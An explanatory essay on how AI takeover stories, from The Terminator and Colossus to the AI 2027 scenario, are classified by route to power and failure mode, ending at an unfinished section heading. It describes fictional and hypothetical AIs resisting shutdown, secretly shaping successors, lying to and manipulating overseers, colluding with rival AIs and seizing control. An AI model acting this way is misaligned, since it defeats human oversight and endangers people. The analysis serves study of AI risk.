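# How Fictional and Public AI Takeover Scenarios Are Classified by Route to Power and Mode of Failure

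## AI takeover scenarios and the ways of sorting them

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems whose goals people would not endorse make the most consequential decisions about the future. This closely follows the definition in *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* (Clarke and Martin, 2021), which is about who makes the decisions and does not require robots or deaths. If AI systems ran every ministry and central bank for their own ends, and nobody could overrule them, that would be a takeover even if every citizen stayed alive and comfortable.

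The idea of an AI takeover is much older than the technology. In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), a country bans machinery for fear of what it may become. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot" to science fiction, manufactured servants kill most of humanity. Researchers and campaigners have since written scenarios that they present as possible. Some have also tried to sort these scenarios into kinds, because two people who both worry about "AI takeover" may have different events in mind.

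### The basic terms

A scenario is a description of a sequence of events, whether fictional or seriously considered possible, such as a few pages on how a government hands its power grid to an AI system and cannot get it back. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats scenarios as sets of plausible futures rather than precise predictions, and reports a dispute about detailed ones. Proponents like the detail because critics must then name the step they find implausible. Sceptics answer that a series of plausible steps can add up to an implausible story. Arithmetic supports the sceptics on any single storyline, since ten steps, each 90 per cent likely given the steps before it, have a joint probability of about 35 per cent. But many storylines can lead to the same outcome, so the outcome may be much more likely than any one story about it, which is a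 reason to group scenarios into classes before judging them.

A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds people in nearly all intellectual tasks. It would outdo the best chemists, lawyers and diplomats at their own work, so a program that only beats every grandmaster at chess is not a superintelligence. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to defeat all opposition, such as a state would have if it owned the world's only nuclear weapons and nobody else could build any. The two ideas often appear together because a superintelligence might gain such a lead, but a takeover as defined above requires neither.

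Misalignment is a mismatch between an AI system's goals and what people want from it. In outer misalignment, developers train the system on an objective that does not capture what people want. A police system that learns to reduce *reported* crime, for instance, might discourage people from reporting it. In inner misalignment, the system ends up with a different goal from the one its developers trained it on. For example, it might learn to avoid being switched off and behave well only while doing so helps it stay on. Clarke and Martin compare inner misalignment with human evolution, which selected people for spreading their genes but produced creatures who care about many other things.

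A takeover is unipolar if one AI system or actor ends up in control, and multipolar if many do. A military system that rules alone would be a unipolar case. Thousands of AI-run companies that together steer the economy, with no one able to stop them, would be a multipolar one.

Laws and company safety policies more often use the term "loss of control", which means that AI systems operate outside human control and regaining it is very difficult or impossible. This can happen on a smaller scale than a takeover. For example, a model that copied itself to rented servers and could not be removed would be out of control, even if it had little effect on anyone's future.

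### Three stories

In James Cameron's film *The Terminator* (1984), the American military puts a computer network called Skynet in charge of its defences. Skynet comes to see all people as a threat, starts a nuclear war that kills most of them, and has its machines round up the survivors. By 2029 a human resistance is close to victory, and Skynet sends a cyborg back to 1984 to kill the mother of the resistance's leader so that he is never born.

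*Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), Joseph Sargent's film of a novel by D. F. Jones, also begins with a defence computer. The United States gives Colossus full control of its nuclear weapons, and Colossus soon detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian. The two machines link up, and when both governments cut the link, each machine fires a missile at the other's country to force them to restore it. The machines then merge, announce an end to war, and offer humanity a choice between peace under their rule and "the peace of unburied dead". The engineers secretly try to disarm the missiles, but Colossus has been watching and detonates two of them as a warning.

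In Jack Williamson's novelette "With Folded Hands" (1947), small black robots take control without a war on Earth. They arrive in an American town under a Prime Directive "to serve and obey and guard men from harm". They work for nothing, so they soon replace the police and the bank tellers and ruin Underhill, who sells simpler machines. Then they forbid anything that might hurt anyone. They operate on the brains of people who resist, including their own inventor, who wakes up content. At the end, Underhill sits with his hands folded because there is nothing left for him to do.

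### Four questions that classifications often mix

A reader could classify each story in four separate ways: by who or what takes power, the route to power, the failure mode, and the ending. The route to power is the means of gaining control, such as military force, economic dependence, persuasion or a handover by people. The failure mode is what went wrong to allow the takeover, such as a badly chosen goal, deliberate misuse or competition that nobody could stop.

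| | *The Terminator* | *Colossus* | "With Folded Hands" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what takes power | One military network | Two defence computers that merge | Identical robots from one distant planet |
| Route | Nuclear attack, after a handover of the weapons | Nuclear threats, after a handover of the weapons | Free services that people come to depend on, then compulsion |
| Failure | The network turns on the people it was meant to defend | The computer pursues its goal, preventing war, at any cost to freedom | The robots pursue their goal, preventing harm, at any cost to freedom |
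| How it ends | Most people die, and the survivors fight back | Humanity lives under absolute rule | Humanity lives on, safe and helpless |

*The Terminator* and *Colossus* share a route to power, in which a government gives a computer control of its nuclear arsenal and then cannot take it back. Their modes of failure differ, because Skynet attacks the side it was built to protect, while Colossus does what its makers asked for in a way they never wanted. "With Folded Hands" has the same mode of failure as *Colossus*, but its route to power involves no weapons.

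(Outer misalignment is a fair label for Colossus and the robots, though only by analogy, because nobody in either story trains anything in the modern sense. Skynet looks more like a case of inner misalignment, but the film explains so little about its goals that this is a guess.)

The difference matters in practice because it affects which safeguards would work. A better statement of the goal might have saved the people in *Colossus* and in Williamson's town, but there is no reason to think it would have stopped Skynet. Requiring humans to make launch decisions would have blocked both defence computers, but not the robots that took over by being useful. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same point about real risks. It argues that misalignment, harmful human use, organisational failure and competitive deployment may have different causes and call for different safeguards,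 and that their ability to interact is no reason to treat them as a single risk.

Many published schemes still mix answers to different questions. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, surveys more than a dozen overviews of catastrophic AI risk and finds their categories "fairly subjective". One overview has four headings: malicious use, AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. "Rogue AIs" describes who takes power, while "AI race" describes what went wrong. If a company hurrying to beat a rival skips its safety tests and releases a system that escapes control, that event fits three of the four headings.

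Scenarios also need to be sorted carefully by how they end. Bales argues in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that a takeover could disempower humanity in several senses, which a split between survival and extinction would hide. Forbin, the designer of Colossus, and Williamson's inventor both survive, but Forbin knows he has lost his freedom, while the inventor no longer even wants to object.

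### Trees and variables

A taxonomy is a set of categories with stated rules for placing cases in them. It can take two forms, one of which is a tree, where the answer to each question sends a case down a single branch. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) uses a tree to classify events in which AI leads to the death of all or almost all people. The first question is whether the deaths were intended. If not, the event is classed as unintentional. If so, the next question is whether the intent was that of states, institutions, individuals or AI itself. Every such event fits at least one of the five resulting categories, and an event that fits several is placed in the first that matches.

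The rule makes the branches exclusive, but changing their order would reclassify some cases even if the facts stayed the same. States come before AI, so a war in which a government and its AI system both mean to kill counts as a killing by a state, and the AI category holds only cases that no earlier category covers. The tree also covers only the outcome it starts from. *The Terminator* would be classified as intentional killing by AI if Skynet had succeeded in wiping out humanity. *Colossus* and "With Folded Hands" have no place on the tree because most people in them survive.

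The other form is a set of variables, each one a respect in which cases can differ. *An Improved Method for Taxonomy Development* uses "taxonomy" for this form alone: a set of dimensions, in each of which every object has exactly one characteristic. Chin uses seven:

- intent (deliberate or not)
- competency (the AI succeeds at something harmful, or fails at something useful)
- entity (people, AI or both)
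- polarity (one agent or several)
- linearity (a direct chain of causes, or feedback and cascades)
- reach (harm to those involved, or to outsiders too)
- order (a direct effect, or a consequence of one)

Six of these have two values and one has three, so there are 192 possible combinations. Chin uses them to describe six broad risks. Most combinations are unused, and the classification doesn't show whether those are impossible or nobody has thought about them yet.

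Sorting scenarios by variables preserves information that a tree loses. For example, a reader can use polarity to find every scenario with several AI systems, whatever their other features. But variables represent sequence poorly. "People, deliberate, one agent" describes a type of case but not what happens first. Chin therefore adds a separate pathway for each risk, from a hazard through an event to its consequences. The route to power fits more naturally in that pathway than among the seven dimensions.

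Biologists have long faced a similar choice. *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems* (Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann, 2013) describes two schools, one that groups organisms by measured similarity and one that groups them by descent. Two species can be closely related and look little alike. Similarly, *Colossus* is close to "With Folded Hands" when takeover stories are sorted by failure, but close to *The Terminator* when they are sorted by visible events.

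Nickerson and colleagues also describe three ways to choose categories. A researcher can deduce them from a theory, derive them from a collection of cases, or write down whatever seems sensible. After reviewing 73 papers that proposed new taxonomies, they judged that information systems research had mostly used the third, ad hoc approach.

### Tests of a taxonomy

Computer security researchers had the same problem in the 1990s, when every response team used its own words for the same attacks. In *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents*, Howard and Longstaff (1998) wanted categories that were mutually exclusive, exhaustive, unambiguous, repeatable, accepted and useful. General acceptance takes years to show, but the other five criteria can be reduced to four questions that anyone can ask about a new scheme.

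The categories in a classification may overlap. Howard and Longstaff pointed out that a popular list of 24 computer attack terms had separate entries for viruses and logic bombs, although a virus may contain a logic bomb. Attackers also combine methods, so one attack can belong in several categories even if the methods are distinct. Likewise, an AI takeover by persuasion and then force would fit two categories. The usual solutions are to set a rule for which category takes priority, as in Critch and Tsimerman's tree, or to classify each step of the story separately.

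One test of a classification is whether it covers every case, but a scheme can technically pass without being useful, either by adding an "other" category or by making its categories broad enough to hold anything. Howard and Longstaff conceded that three results (corrupted information, leaked information and denied service) covered most computer attacks, but objected that such a short list gave little insight.

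Two readers may classify the same story differently. Williamson's robots arrive in great numbers, which suggests a multipolar takeover, but their inventor tries to stop all of them by attacking one planet, which suggests a single system. In the 1984 film, Skynet attacks because it judges humanity a threat, while in the 1991 sequel it attacks after its operators panic and try to shut it down. A reader who treats the series as one case may therefore record a different failure from a reader who watched only the first film. Readers also have to decide whether Skynet's rule counts as a takeover if it lasts only a few decades, since the resistance is about to win.

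Published schemes have similar weaknesses. Chin classifies the reach of mass-casualty weapons as "internalized", meaning that the harm falls mainly on those directly involved. A second reader could easily choose the opposite value, since most of the victims would be bystanders.

The most important test of a taxonomy is probably whether it helps anyone decide anything, because a taxonomy cannot itself be true or false. Nickerson and colleagues treat taxonomies as material for theories, which can be true or false. Chin tries to meet this test by attaching safety measures to the values of each variable, such as checks on customers' identity where the harm is deliberate and analysis of past failures where it is not.

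Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, come closest to an actual trial. They wanted to know what a government must be able to do in an AI crisis. They distrusted hand-picked scenarios because 12 of the 15 planning scenarios used by FEMA, the US emergency agency, had concerned terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities that planners drew from them. So they took four classes of threat (power concentration, loss of control, AI combined with biological attacks, and AI combined with cyber attacks) and crossed each with three yes-or-no variables, such as whether anyone intended the harm, which gave eight combinations per class. They then rated which government capabilities each scenario would call for.

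The number of capabilities a scenario required varied about as much within classes as between them. For planning, a scenario's position on the underlying variables therefore seemed to matter more than the label "loss of control". The evidence is thin, since the team rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and presents the result as an illustration of the method. If a larger panel of raters found the same, that would be evidence against schemes that use only a handful of named threats.

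## What coding of films and novels finds

In content analysis, a researcher chooses a set of films or texts, defines categories, assigns each work to them by stated rules (a step called coding), checks whether a second person following the same rules reaches the same answers, and counts the works in each category. This method could show how common each kind of takeover story is, which three hand-picked examples cannot. So far, researchers have coded hundreds of films and novels, but mostly for theme or mood, and few have coded how the machines gain power.

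### Choosing the works

No complete list of stories about AI exists, so every count depends on how the stories are selected. *Threat, liberation and relationship*, Kurpicz-Briki's article about a German study of AI films, reports that a search for "artificial intelligence" on the film database IMDb returned 735 titles in 2020. For that study, *Künstliche Intelligenz im Film*, Hammele narrowed the field to 71 feature films released between 1970 and 2020. She kept Western productions set in a familiar-looking future on Earth and left out documentaries, cyborgs and robots from other planets. A faithful film of Williamson's "With Folded Hands" would not have qualified, because its robots come from another planet.

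Peiro, Loup and Aroles (2025) selected films more broadly for *The Fictional Archetypes of AI*. They searched IMDb for keywords about robots and AI and kept 113 cinema films, including the Star Wars series. One of their six categories consists mainly of Star Wars, and Hammele's rules would have removed most of it.

Some researchers study only works that many people have seen. For *Who makes AI?*, a study of how films portray AI researchers, a Cambridge team narrowed more than 1,400 films to the 142 most influential, according to Gates Cambridge's *Films entrench gender inequality in AI*. This filter works better for studying what audiences have absorbed than what writers have imagined, since an obscure novel may contain a route to power that no blockbuster has used.

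Selecting films by popularity can also leave a sample too small to separate a trend from chance. IMDb tags 186 feature films released between 2014 and 2024 with "artificial intelligence", and taking only the most popular one from each year leaves 11, five of them about Marvel superheroes. In the six films up to 2019, AI mostly helps the heroes, and only *Avengers: Age of Ultron* makes it a clear threat. AI manipulates or threatens people in three of the five films from 2020 on. This difference is weak evidence that portrayals of AI grew darker, because if four threatening films were placed at random across the eleven years, three or more would fall in the last five years about one time in five.

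Keyword searches miss much of the older fiction, because authors wrote about thinking machines long before anyone used the term "artificial intelligence". Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022), in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, therefore worked with seven specialists from Japan's association of science fiction writers, who nominated AIs from any medium. The final sample had 115 characters and systems from works published between 1912 and 2019, of which 93 first appeared in novels and only seven in films. Where several works contained similar AIs, the specialists kept only the original. A much-imitated type therefore counts once, and the sample shows the variety of fictional AIs better than how often each type appears.

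### What the categories record

Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, surveyed 300 works, some fictional and some not, and found four hopes, each with a matching fear:

- immortality, or much longer lives, against inhumanity, the loss of one's identity
- ease, or a life free of work, against obsolescence
- gratification, as AI fulfils people's desires, against alienation, as people stop needing each other
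- dominance, or power over others, against uprising, in which AI turns on its makers

Control links each hope to its fear, and *Colossus* shows this clearly in the last pair. The American government builds the computer to gain an advantage over the Soviet Union, and the computer then subdues both countries. The scheme was designed to sort stories by what people want and dread, not by route to power, so "uprising" is a very broad category for takeovers. It covers both Skynet's nuclear war and Colossus's blackmail. "With Folded Hands" fits "obsolescence" at least as well as "uprising", since Underhill ends the story with nothing left to do.

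Hammele sorted films by plot structure, and Kurpicz-Briki gives the counts. In the threat narrative, an AI endangers a whole society (15 films) or individuals (14). In the liberation narrative, an AI tries to escape people who want to imprison, reprogram or destroy it, and it resembles either an adult (11) or a child or adolescent (10). The relationship narrative covers romances (13), parents and children (3) and friendships (4). The counts total 70, one short of the full sample.

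The liberation films make the scheme awkward to use for studying risk. In these 21 films, an AI tries to escape human control and is presented as good, but a safety researcher might classify the same event as loss of control. A film's category therefore depends partly on whose side the film-makers take. Hammele also finds that films since 2010 increasingly mix the three narratives, which blurs the categories.

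Osawa and colleagues scored each AI on traits such as friendliness, consciousness, learning ability, human shape and connection to a network, and did not code the plot. They then used a statistical procedure to group AIs with similar scores, which produced four types: human-like characters (46), "buddies" such as intelligent vehicles (26), infrastructure (25) and simple machines (18). HAL 9000, the computer that turns on its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), counts as a buddy because it runs a spaceship, and Skynet counts as infrastructure.

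### Checking agreement between coders

Two people can disagree about a film even with the rules in front of them. A common measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa, which discounts matches that luck would produce anyway:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here p₀ is the share of cases on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would be expected to agree by chance, given how often each uses each category. Suppose two coders each call half of 100 films "threatening" and agree on 90. They would be expected to agree on 50 by chance, so kappa is 0.8. If each coder instead calls 90 films threatening and they still agree on 90, kappa drops to 0.44, because coders who put nearly everything in one category would be expected to agree on 82 by chance.

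Two experts scored the traits for Osawa and colleagues with high agreement (a kappa of 0.86), but many of these traits are easy to see. For example, an animal-shaped AI scored 0.25 for human shape, and one with a human part such as a hand scored 0.75. Motives are much harder to code. Murphy, whose book *AI in the Movies* draws on more than 50 films, calls HAL's motives ambiguous in an article for The Conversation (2024), and two careful coders could easily give HAL different failure modes. A researcher who works alone can code everything twice, a week apart, but this tests only the researcher's own consistency, and another person might still read the film differently.

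### Letting software do the coding

Software lets researchers study larger samples, but it also changes what they measure. Peiro and colleagues collected synopses of their 113 films, 565 pages in all, and analysed them with Alceste, a program that cuts a text into short units and groups those with similar vocabulary. It placed 73 per cent of the text in six classes. The researchers then named each class based on its typical words and films: "antagonist" (27 per cent of the classified text), "support" (22), "relationship" (17), "production" (14), "rule" (12) and "institution" (8). These are shares of text, so a film with a longer synopsis counts for more.

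The typical words of the "antagonist" class include "door", "gun", "truck" and "shoot", and the Terminator films dominate it. The "institution" class, which includes *Colossus*, has words such as "computer", "soviet", "president" and "military". The program separated the two stories even though the machines in both gain power by being handed a nuclear arsenal. *The Terminator* spends nearly all its running time on a chase and covers Skynet's takeover in a few lines of dialogue, and a synopsis of the film does much the same. Vocabulary therefore reflects what happens on screen reasonably well, but it is a bad guide to how the machines came to power.

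Peiro and colleagues also placed the classes on two axes, one running from individual AIs to whole systems and the other from helping humanity to harming it. The corner for systems that harm humanity is the closest to a takeover category because it separates a world under machine rule from a fight with a single robot, but it doesn't distinguish machines that seized power from those that people put in charge.

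Stat Significant's *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies*, a newsletter article, covers by far the most films. Its author trained a model to read more than 24,000 Wikipedia film summaries, identify AI characters and classify each as friend or foe. AI appears in nearly 15 per cent of this decade's mainstream films. It is a villain about half the time, a share that has stayed constant for seventy years. A villain may only want to rob a bank or kill one astronaut, so this share doesn't support the author's joke that films give AI a 50 per cent chance of seeking "our annihilation".

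Language models can also code works from memory, though their recall may be inaccurate. To create material for testing the ethics of robots, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025), in *SciFi-Benchmark*, asked a language model to recall the decisive moments in 824 works, most of them fiction, and to write a question about what the AI should do in each moment. People then labelled the answers to a set of 51 questions. The fictional AI's choice matched what people approved of only 21.2 per cent of the time.

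In the model's account of *The Terminator*, Skynet launches its missiles to preserve life on the planet, but in the film it attacks because it regards people as a threat. Sermanet and colleagues point out the error themselves and argue that a benchmark needs difficult decisions more than accurate plots. That seems fair for their purpose, but the error would be serious in a classification by mode of failure, because the model got the failure wrong in probably the most famous takeover story.

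### Sorting films by how they end

*What 100 Years of Movies Say About the Probability of AI Doom*, an informal list by the science fiction author Boyd, codes only the outcome of each film. People avert the threat in 81 of the 157 films, 56 contain no doom, and 20 end in "full doom". Boyd also defines a fourth outcome, in which the threat is still active when the film ends, but gives no count for it. The article's figures are inconsistent. It mentions a dataset of 61 films as well as one of 157, and it puts full doom at roughly one film in nine, although 20 out of 157 is closer to one in eight.

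The definition of full doom is useful because it includes permanent subordination to machines as well as extinction. This is close to defining a takeover by who makes the decisions, and it puts *Colossus* among the full-doom films even though almost everybody in it survives. Boyd classifies the original *Terminator* as "averted", with some hesitation, because the heroine destroys the cyborg that hunts her. Yet in the future that the film describes, a nuclear war has already killed most of humanity. Coding outcomes therefore requires a rule about which point in the story to judge and, for stories with time travel, which timeline counts.

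The available figures for how often fictional AI is dangerous differ widely, mainly because each one measures something else.

| Source | What the figure measures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Peiro and colleagues | Classified synopsis text in the "antagonist" class | 27% |
| Kurpicz-Briki, on Hammele's films | Films with a threat narrative | 41% |
| Stat Significant | AI characters in the role of villain | About 50% |
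| Boyd | Films with a threat, averted or not | 64% |
| Sermanet and colleagues | Fictional decisions that people would not approve | 79% |

The last figure is high partly because the researchers looked for moments of moral decision, and a robot that simply does its job rarely faces one. Boyd's figure of 13 per cent, from 20 films, comes closest to the share of stories in which AI takes over, but none of the five figures measures that share.

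### What the codes leave out

What these schemes record about route to power is mostly incidental. The best evidence comes from Hammele, who found that the danger in threat narratives had more to do with toughness and physical strength from the 1970s to the 1990s, but came from cunning, manipulation and networking in the 2010s. This shift is compatible with the steady share of villains in the Stat Significant count and with Murphy's judgement that fear of AI stays "remarkably consistent" on film. Film-makers may have kept AI about as frightening as before while giving it new methods. But nearly half of Hammele's threat films endanger only individuals, so the shift concerns how machines attack people in general, and it is unclear whether it holds for takeovers.

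Osawa and colleagues found that every infrastructure-type AI in their sample dates from 1970 or later. People depend on such systems, which gives them an obvious route to power. But infrastructure AIs averaged 0.82 out of 1 for friendliness, almost the same as human-like characters at 0.84. The codes therefore show that an AI had the opportunity to take control, but not whether it did.

On routes to power, Boyd argues that people in films can usually shoot or unplug a single robot but struggle against an AI that runs the weapons, the police or the city, and that doom becomes more likely once nobody can opt out. The examples fit, but Boyd did not count how many averted threats also involved infrastructure. In *WarGames* (1983), for example, a military computer almost starts a nuclear war and then stops. His five types of story also have the familiar fault of mixing criteria. "The killer robot"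 describes a body, "the system that decides it knows better" describes a failure, and "military AI" describes a use, so *The Terminator* appears under both "the killer robot" and "military AI".

Almost no coding scheme records the mode of failure. The codes "villain", "threat" and "uprising" describe what the AI does to people, but not why people were vulnerable to it. A film about a company that skips its safety tests and one about a general who ignores a warning would receive the same code if both ended with a killer robot. Film scholars could borrow categories of cause from risk researchers. Coding the route to power would also require coding each step of a story separately, since a single label for *The Terminator* would omit either the handover of control or the attack.

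### Why fiction may mislead

Even if someone coded a thousand stories for route and failure, the counts would reflect the pressures on fiction writers. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024), a survey of methods for thinking about the future of AI, gives four reasons why fiction is an unreliable guide.

Writers need to entertain because their income depends on how many people like their work, especially when a film is expensive to make. An entertaining story may not be a good forecast, since audiences tire of complexity and are drawn to extremes. Boyd's list is at least consistent with this. People stop the danger in 81 of the 101 films that end in either an averted threat or full doom. Boyd remarks that it is hard to make a sequel to a film in which everyone loses.

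Fiction also favors AIs with faces and bodies because they are easier to film and describe, so audiences see many robots and few algorithms, networks or swarms. Skynet never appears in the 1984 film *The Terminator*, where the audience instead sees a robot played by Arnold Schwarzenegger. Print fiction shows the same preference, even though it needs no actors. Three of the four types of AI that Osawa and colleagues found scored above 0.9 out of 1 for physical presence, and the human-like type was the largest.

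The third problem is a lack of diversity. Avin notes that writers from marginalised groups have used science fiction to be heard, but that most attention still goes to a few very popular works. *Who makes AI?* counted 116 AI researchers in 86 films, and only nine were women. Studies of fiction can further narrow the range of works considered. Hammele left out everything made outside the West, while 107 of the 115 AIs in the Osawa sample came from Japan or the United States.

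Finally, writers have limited accountability, because audiences and critics judge whether a film is good and rarely whether it helped anyone prepare for the future. Avin concedes that experts who try to predict the future of AI also tend to do badly, so fiction may not be displacing anything much better.

Avin gives these as reasons for caution but doesn't measure the size of each distortion. The first two matter most for the study of takeovers, because a battle is more entertaining than a procurement decision and a robot is easier to show than a gradual growth of dependence. The writers also may not be trying to describe AI at all. Hammele concludes that AI in film nearly always stands for something else. The revolt in Čapek's *R.U.R.*, for example, is a revolt of forced labourers, and an essay in The Conversation traces later robot uprisings, including those in the Terminator and Matrix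 films, back to that revolt.

### Malice, indifference and the length of the war

These studies give some support to a complaint often made by people who write about AI risk, that fiction shows hateful machines fighting long wars, whereas researchers expect an indifferent AI that wins quickly and harms people as a side effect of something else. According to Kurpicz-Briki, AI is evil in the films that Hammele classed as threats, and the largest class of synopsis text often mentions guns. But none of the studies coded the AI's motive separately from its role or measured how long a takeover lasts, so they can't show how many stories feature hateful machines in long wars.

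Well-known fictional AIs vary in their motives and in how they act on them. Colossus wants to prevent war, and gains power through threats and three nuclear explosions, without a long campaign. The computer in *WarGames* mistakes a nuclear exchange for a game it has been told to play, and gives up when it works out that neither side can win. In *I, Robot* and *Eagle Eye*, machines override people to protect them or their country. Jack Williamson's robots go further and smother everyone with care. Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence in fiction* places Isaac Asimov's robots near them, because a late addition to their laws puts humanity as a whole first, which implies that the robots should guide it benevolently. In *Her* (2013), the AIs outgrow their users and leave.

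Even Skynet is a doubtful case of malice. It attacks because it sees people as a threat, which is closer to self-defence than to hatred. Researchers take a similar worry seriously, that a system might act against anyone able to switch it off. The robots of *R.U.R.* resent people for creating them as servants. "Malice" in the complaint thus covers fear, resentment and excessive obedience, which would call for different precautions.

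An AI can gain control quickly even if people fight it for decades afterwards, a distinction the complaint about long wars misses. In *The Terminator*, the soldier sent back from 2029 says that Skynet decided humanity's fate "in a microsecond". The nuclear attack follows, and the decades of war come after the machines have taken most of what they need. In *The Matrix* (1999), the machines won so long ago that most people don't know there was a war. A coder who recorded only "war" would miss that both takeovers may have been fast.

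Researchers also agree less than the complaint suggests. Avin describes a misaligned superintelligence making the planet uninhabitable "gradually or rapidly", and Critch and Tsimerman's tree includes killings that an AI intends. Speed and indifference are two of several possibilities that researchers discuss, and fiction contains examples of both.

Takeovers by an AI that has no interest in people seem rare in popular film. Such a story is hard to write because it has no antagonist to hate and may give the heroes no time to act. The game *Universal Paperclips* (2017) solves this problem by having the player act as the AI. The player makes paperclips, earns people's trust by being useful, and eventually turns the whole planet into paperclips. Near the end, the AI's probes fight a war that doesn't involve people, against other probes whose goal is no longer to make paperclips.

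## Takeover stories that researchers write for the public

Popular films rarely feature an AI that destroys people only because they are in its way, but some researchers have written stories with that plot. These are public scenarios, which researchers or campaigners publish for general readers as something that could happen. Each follows a single path in detail, as a medical case report follows a single patient. Doctors can learn of a pattern from a case report, but not how common it is. Scenarios have the same limit, and they describe events that have not happened.

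### *AI 2027* and its two endings

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, April 2025). The scenario follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that leads in AI, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain uses each generation of its AI to speed up research on the next. China steals one of OpenBrain's models in early 2027, and both governments come to believe that a lead of a few months could decide which country dominates. By September, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of its Agent-4 model at about fifty times human speed.

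OpenBrain wants its models to follow a written set of goals and rules. But training mostly rewards success at difficult tasks, and can reward honesty only where someone can check the answer. Agent-4 ends up with the goals of doing research, gaining influence and avoiding being shut down, and it treats the rules as an annoyance. It secretly plans to make its successor, Agent-5, loyal to itself. OpenBrain's safety team finds suspicious signs but no proof, and a whistleblower leaks their memo. In October 2027, with DeepCent only two months behind, a joint committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

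In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Officials find Agent-5 so useful that they consult it for hours every day, and it shapes the evidence they see. It persuades the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, while China's AI makes the same claim about the United States to Beijing, so both countries put AI in charge of more and more of their forces. They then sign a peace treaty under which a jointly designed AI, Consensus-1, replaces both systems. The treaty is really a bargain between two misaligned AIs. People live in great comfort until mid-2030, when Consensus-1 wants the land they occupy and kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

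In this story, AI gains control through persuasion and a series of handovers, each of which looks reasonable to the people who approve it. *AI 2027* describes December 2027, two and a half years before the biological attack, as probably the last month in which people had a plausible chance of controlling their future. A coder who recorded only the most violent event would misclassify the route to power as biological attack.

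The failure also fits more than one label. OpenBrain's training rewards answers that merely look honest, which is outer misalignment. It also turns useful habits, such as acquiring knowledge and resources, into goals that Agent-4 pursues for their own sake, which is inner misalignment. The committee could still have stopped using the model, but the main argument against doing so is the fear of losing to DeepCent, which makes competition a second failure alongside misalignment.

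In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down instead. OpenBrain stops copies of Agent-4 from sharing their thoughts, questions them separately and catches them telling contradictory lies. It shuts Agent-4 down and builds a weaker model that reasons in readable English, so researchers can see how its goals have gone wrong and improve its training. Meanwhile, the President uses a defence law to shift rival American companies' computing power to OpenBrain. By spring 2028, the company has a superintelligence that obeys the committee.

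DeepCent is less careful, and its AI is misaligned. That AI betrays the Chinese government by making a secret deal with its American counterpart, and the American AI reports the talks to the White House. In 2030 the two AIs help bring about a bloodless coup in China, and countries join a world government under American control.

The two endings of *AI 2027* differ at the branch point only in the vote, but comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of that human decision, because the slowdown ending also needs the new safety research to work within months. *AI 2027* acknowledges that this ending makes optimistic technical assumptions. It favors the decision to slow down but doesn't recommend either ending as a plan.

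If takeover is defined by who makes the decisions, the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* is not an AI takeover, except perhaps in China. A small committee holds the real power, and the scenario leaves open whether its members keep it. In a short summary, Rodriguez and Cox nevertheless describe the scenario's alternative to extinction as an "irreversible concentration of power". Anyone classifying such stories would need a rule for open endings.

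### How the authors have revised it

*AI 2027* was meant to be accurate, and its authors have compared the story with events as its dates have passed. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for very capable AI to arrive, but never a certainty, and their median dates were somewhat later.

At first their forecasts moved further into the future. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* covered an updated forecast of autonomous AI coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the story's pace, so a year in the story would take about eighteen months. They later raised the figure to about 75 per cent.

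In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that progress was running at 70 to 90 per cent of the pace in the scenario.

The largest change came in November 2026, after the evaluation group METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this would put the acceleration due to AI five months ahead of the story. They all now expect that, without a deliberate slowdown, there will be an AI in 2027 that a company would rather rely on than its entire human research staff. METR's estimate is rough, however, and the group would not have been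 surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times.

These revisions test the beginning of the story much better than the takeover. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an assessment by *MIT Technology Review*, the scenario has been largely right about revenue, spending, power use, coding and hacking, and weaker on how AI would affect society. That weakness matters because the route to power in *AI 2027* runs through politics and institutions. In their August review, the AI Futures Project forecasters judged that China had not yet merged its AI projects into one national effort, which it does in mid-2026 in the story. Their biggest error was expecting public concern about AI to grow faster than surveys show, although they suspect they chose a poor survey question. In the story, public pressure is one of two reasons the committee slows down.

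AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), the successor to *AI 2027*, is a recommendation. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 and verify each other's compliance. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that AI companies would have to be open about everything except their model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, calls the new scenario a wish list in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The scenario targets the race between countries and the secrecy inside companies that featured in *AI 2027*, so it shows which failures its authors think governments could prevent.

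### Sable and the Omega Team

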